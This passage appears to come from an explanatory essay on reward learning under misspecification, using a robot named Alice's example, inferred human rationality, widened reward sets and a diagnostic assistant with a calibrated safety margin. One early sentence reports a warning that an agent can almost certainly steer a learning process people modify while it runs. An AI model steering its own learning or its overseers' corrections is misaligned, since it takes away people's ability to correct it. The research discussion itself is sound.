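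The drawback is that the designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including which hypothetical to use and what counts as asking or as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. But designers often discover their mistakes late. If Alice adds a feature for flower beds after watching her robot, she is probably modifying the process while it runs. A process that prevents the robot from influencing it may therefore also block some of her corrections.

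### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer $\beta$ together with the reward instead of fixing $\beta$. If a person's input looks poor under every candidate reward, the inferred $\beta$ is low. The robot then learns little from the input and treats the low value as a sign that something may be missing from its candidates.

This would help with Alice's ten answers. A robot that initially considered a $\beta$ of 0.02 and a $\beta$ of 1 equally likely would come to favor 0.02 by more than 30 million to one, and it would take the detour. After only her first mistaken answer, however, it would still favor 1 and would cross. The robot needs several inconsistent answers to notice the problem, so it should stay cautious while it collects them.

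Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a wish outside the candidate set can be mistaken for slight noise. This is more likely with a rich set, because almost any single input fits some candidate. Only a larger and more varied collection of inputs might rule out every candidate.

An answer from Alice that the robot had considered impossible is a clearer warning. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then revert to a safe baseline. Alice can't give such an answer if she has to pick from a fixed menu, so it would help to let her reject the whole menu or describe what she wants in her own way.

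### Wider models and lasting caution

The designer can also widen the set of candidate rewards. In the colour example, she could add a weight that applies only when a cell is both red and green. The rewards for asphalt, sand and grass would then no longer determine the reward for lava. A worst-case planner would have a reason to take the detour, and asking the designer about lava would become informative.

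A similar approach works for the model of the person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) requires a model that covers the person's actual beliefs but need not match them exactly. But robustness to bad answers doesn't by itself make up for leaving the true reward out of the candidates. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) presents a method designed to learn despite an unknown set of false answers, yet it still assumes that the true reward is among its candidates.

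After widening the set, the robot usually needs more answers to narrow it. Widening can also lose good information. The robot in Merker and colleagues' paper discards its beliefs about features that a teacher seems to have neglected. When it misjudged a feature that the teacher had in fact demonstrated well, it started with a worse reward and needed answers to recover.

Finally, a system can keep some caution after it stops asking. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, do this for an assistant that questions patients, then reports a leading diagnosis and the alternatives it hasn't ruled out. Questions about reflux can make the assistant more confident in its leading diagnosis without settling whether the patient has acute coronary syndrome, which is much more dangerous. The assistant estimates the loss from stopping now, with extra weight on severe diseases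 it might omit, and adds a safety margin. Zhou and colleagues set the margin by comparing earlier estimates with the actual losses in cases with known diagnoses.

In tests on 490 cases, the actual loss exceeded the estimate 37% of the time without the margin and 7% with it. The average number of questions rose only from 3.3 to 3.6. The assistant still omitted severe diseases 30% of the time, down from 36%.

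The margin is reliable only if new cases resemble the ones used to set it. A hospital may have thousands of past diagnoses to learn from, but a robot encountering lava for the first time has no such record.
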